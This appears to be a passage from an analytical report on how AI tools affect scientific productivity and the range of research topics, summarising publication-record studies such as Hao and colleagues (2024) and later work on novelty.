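Outside AI companies, the largest body of evidence comes from publication records. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. A language model identified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as applying AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

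Teams that used AI had 5.6 members on average, compared with 6.9 for other teams, and most of the difference was in junior scientists. This fits the idea that the burden of knowledge forces researchers into large teams, since an easier way to draw on other people's expertise should then make teams smaller. It also fits a simpler explanation, that AI does routine analysis that junior scientists used to do.

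Part of the gap in output may exist because productive scientists are more likely to take up new methods. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists who had started their careers in similar positions, but those scientists may have differed in ambition or resources. A count of papers is also a poor measure of research productivity, because it leaves out the effort behind each paper and the value of its results.

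The same study found that papers using AI covered a narrower range of subjects, a drawback for science as a whole. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how wide an area a sample of papers covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63% less area than other papers, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of the subfields. Follow-up work by different scientists was also 22% less connected. AI research tended to be concentrated where data were plentiful, and neither funding nor the existing popularity of a topic explained the pattern.

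A system with more knowledge could counteract this loss of range by pointing researchers to neglected questions, or worsen it by pointing them all to the same promising question. If the papers are equally valuable, a 4.63% loss of range is small compared with a threefold increase in papers. But if the missing topics include the start of a new field, the loss of research value could be much larger than 4.63%.

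Studies of novelty disagree. A review by Castellacci and colleagues cites Kusumegi and colleagues' (2025) analysis of 2.1 million preprints, in which scientists who adopted language models produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. The review finds no matching rise in novelty or breakthroughs. By contrast, *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) links the use of AI to more new combinations of existing ideas, more new objects of study and more citations. These results depend on how researchers use AI, and the gains in new objects of study and in citations were high when researchers adapted it to the concepts of their field. If many scientists arrive at the same new ideas, individual papers can become more original while the literature as a whole becomes narrower.

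A system with wide knowledge ought to produce new combinations of ideas, but the link doesn't show that knowledge caused them. The most common methods in the papers Hao and colleagues studied included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which mainly analyse images. A network that classifies cells under a microscope doesn't draw on the research literature or share findings with other networks, but it can still help a scientist publish more by counting cells faster than a person can.
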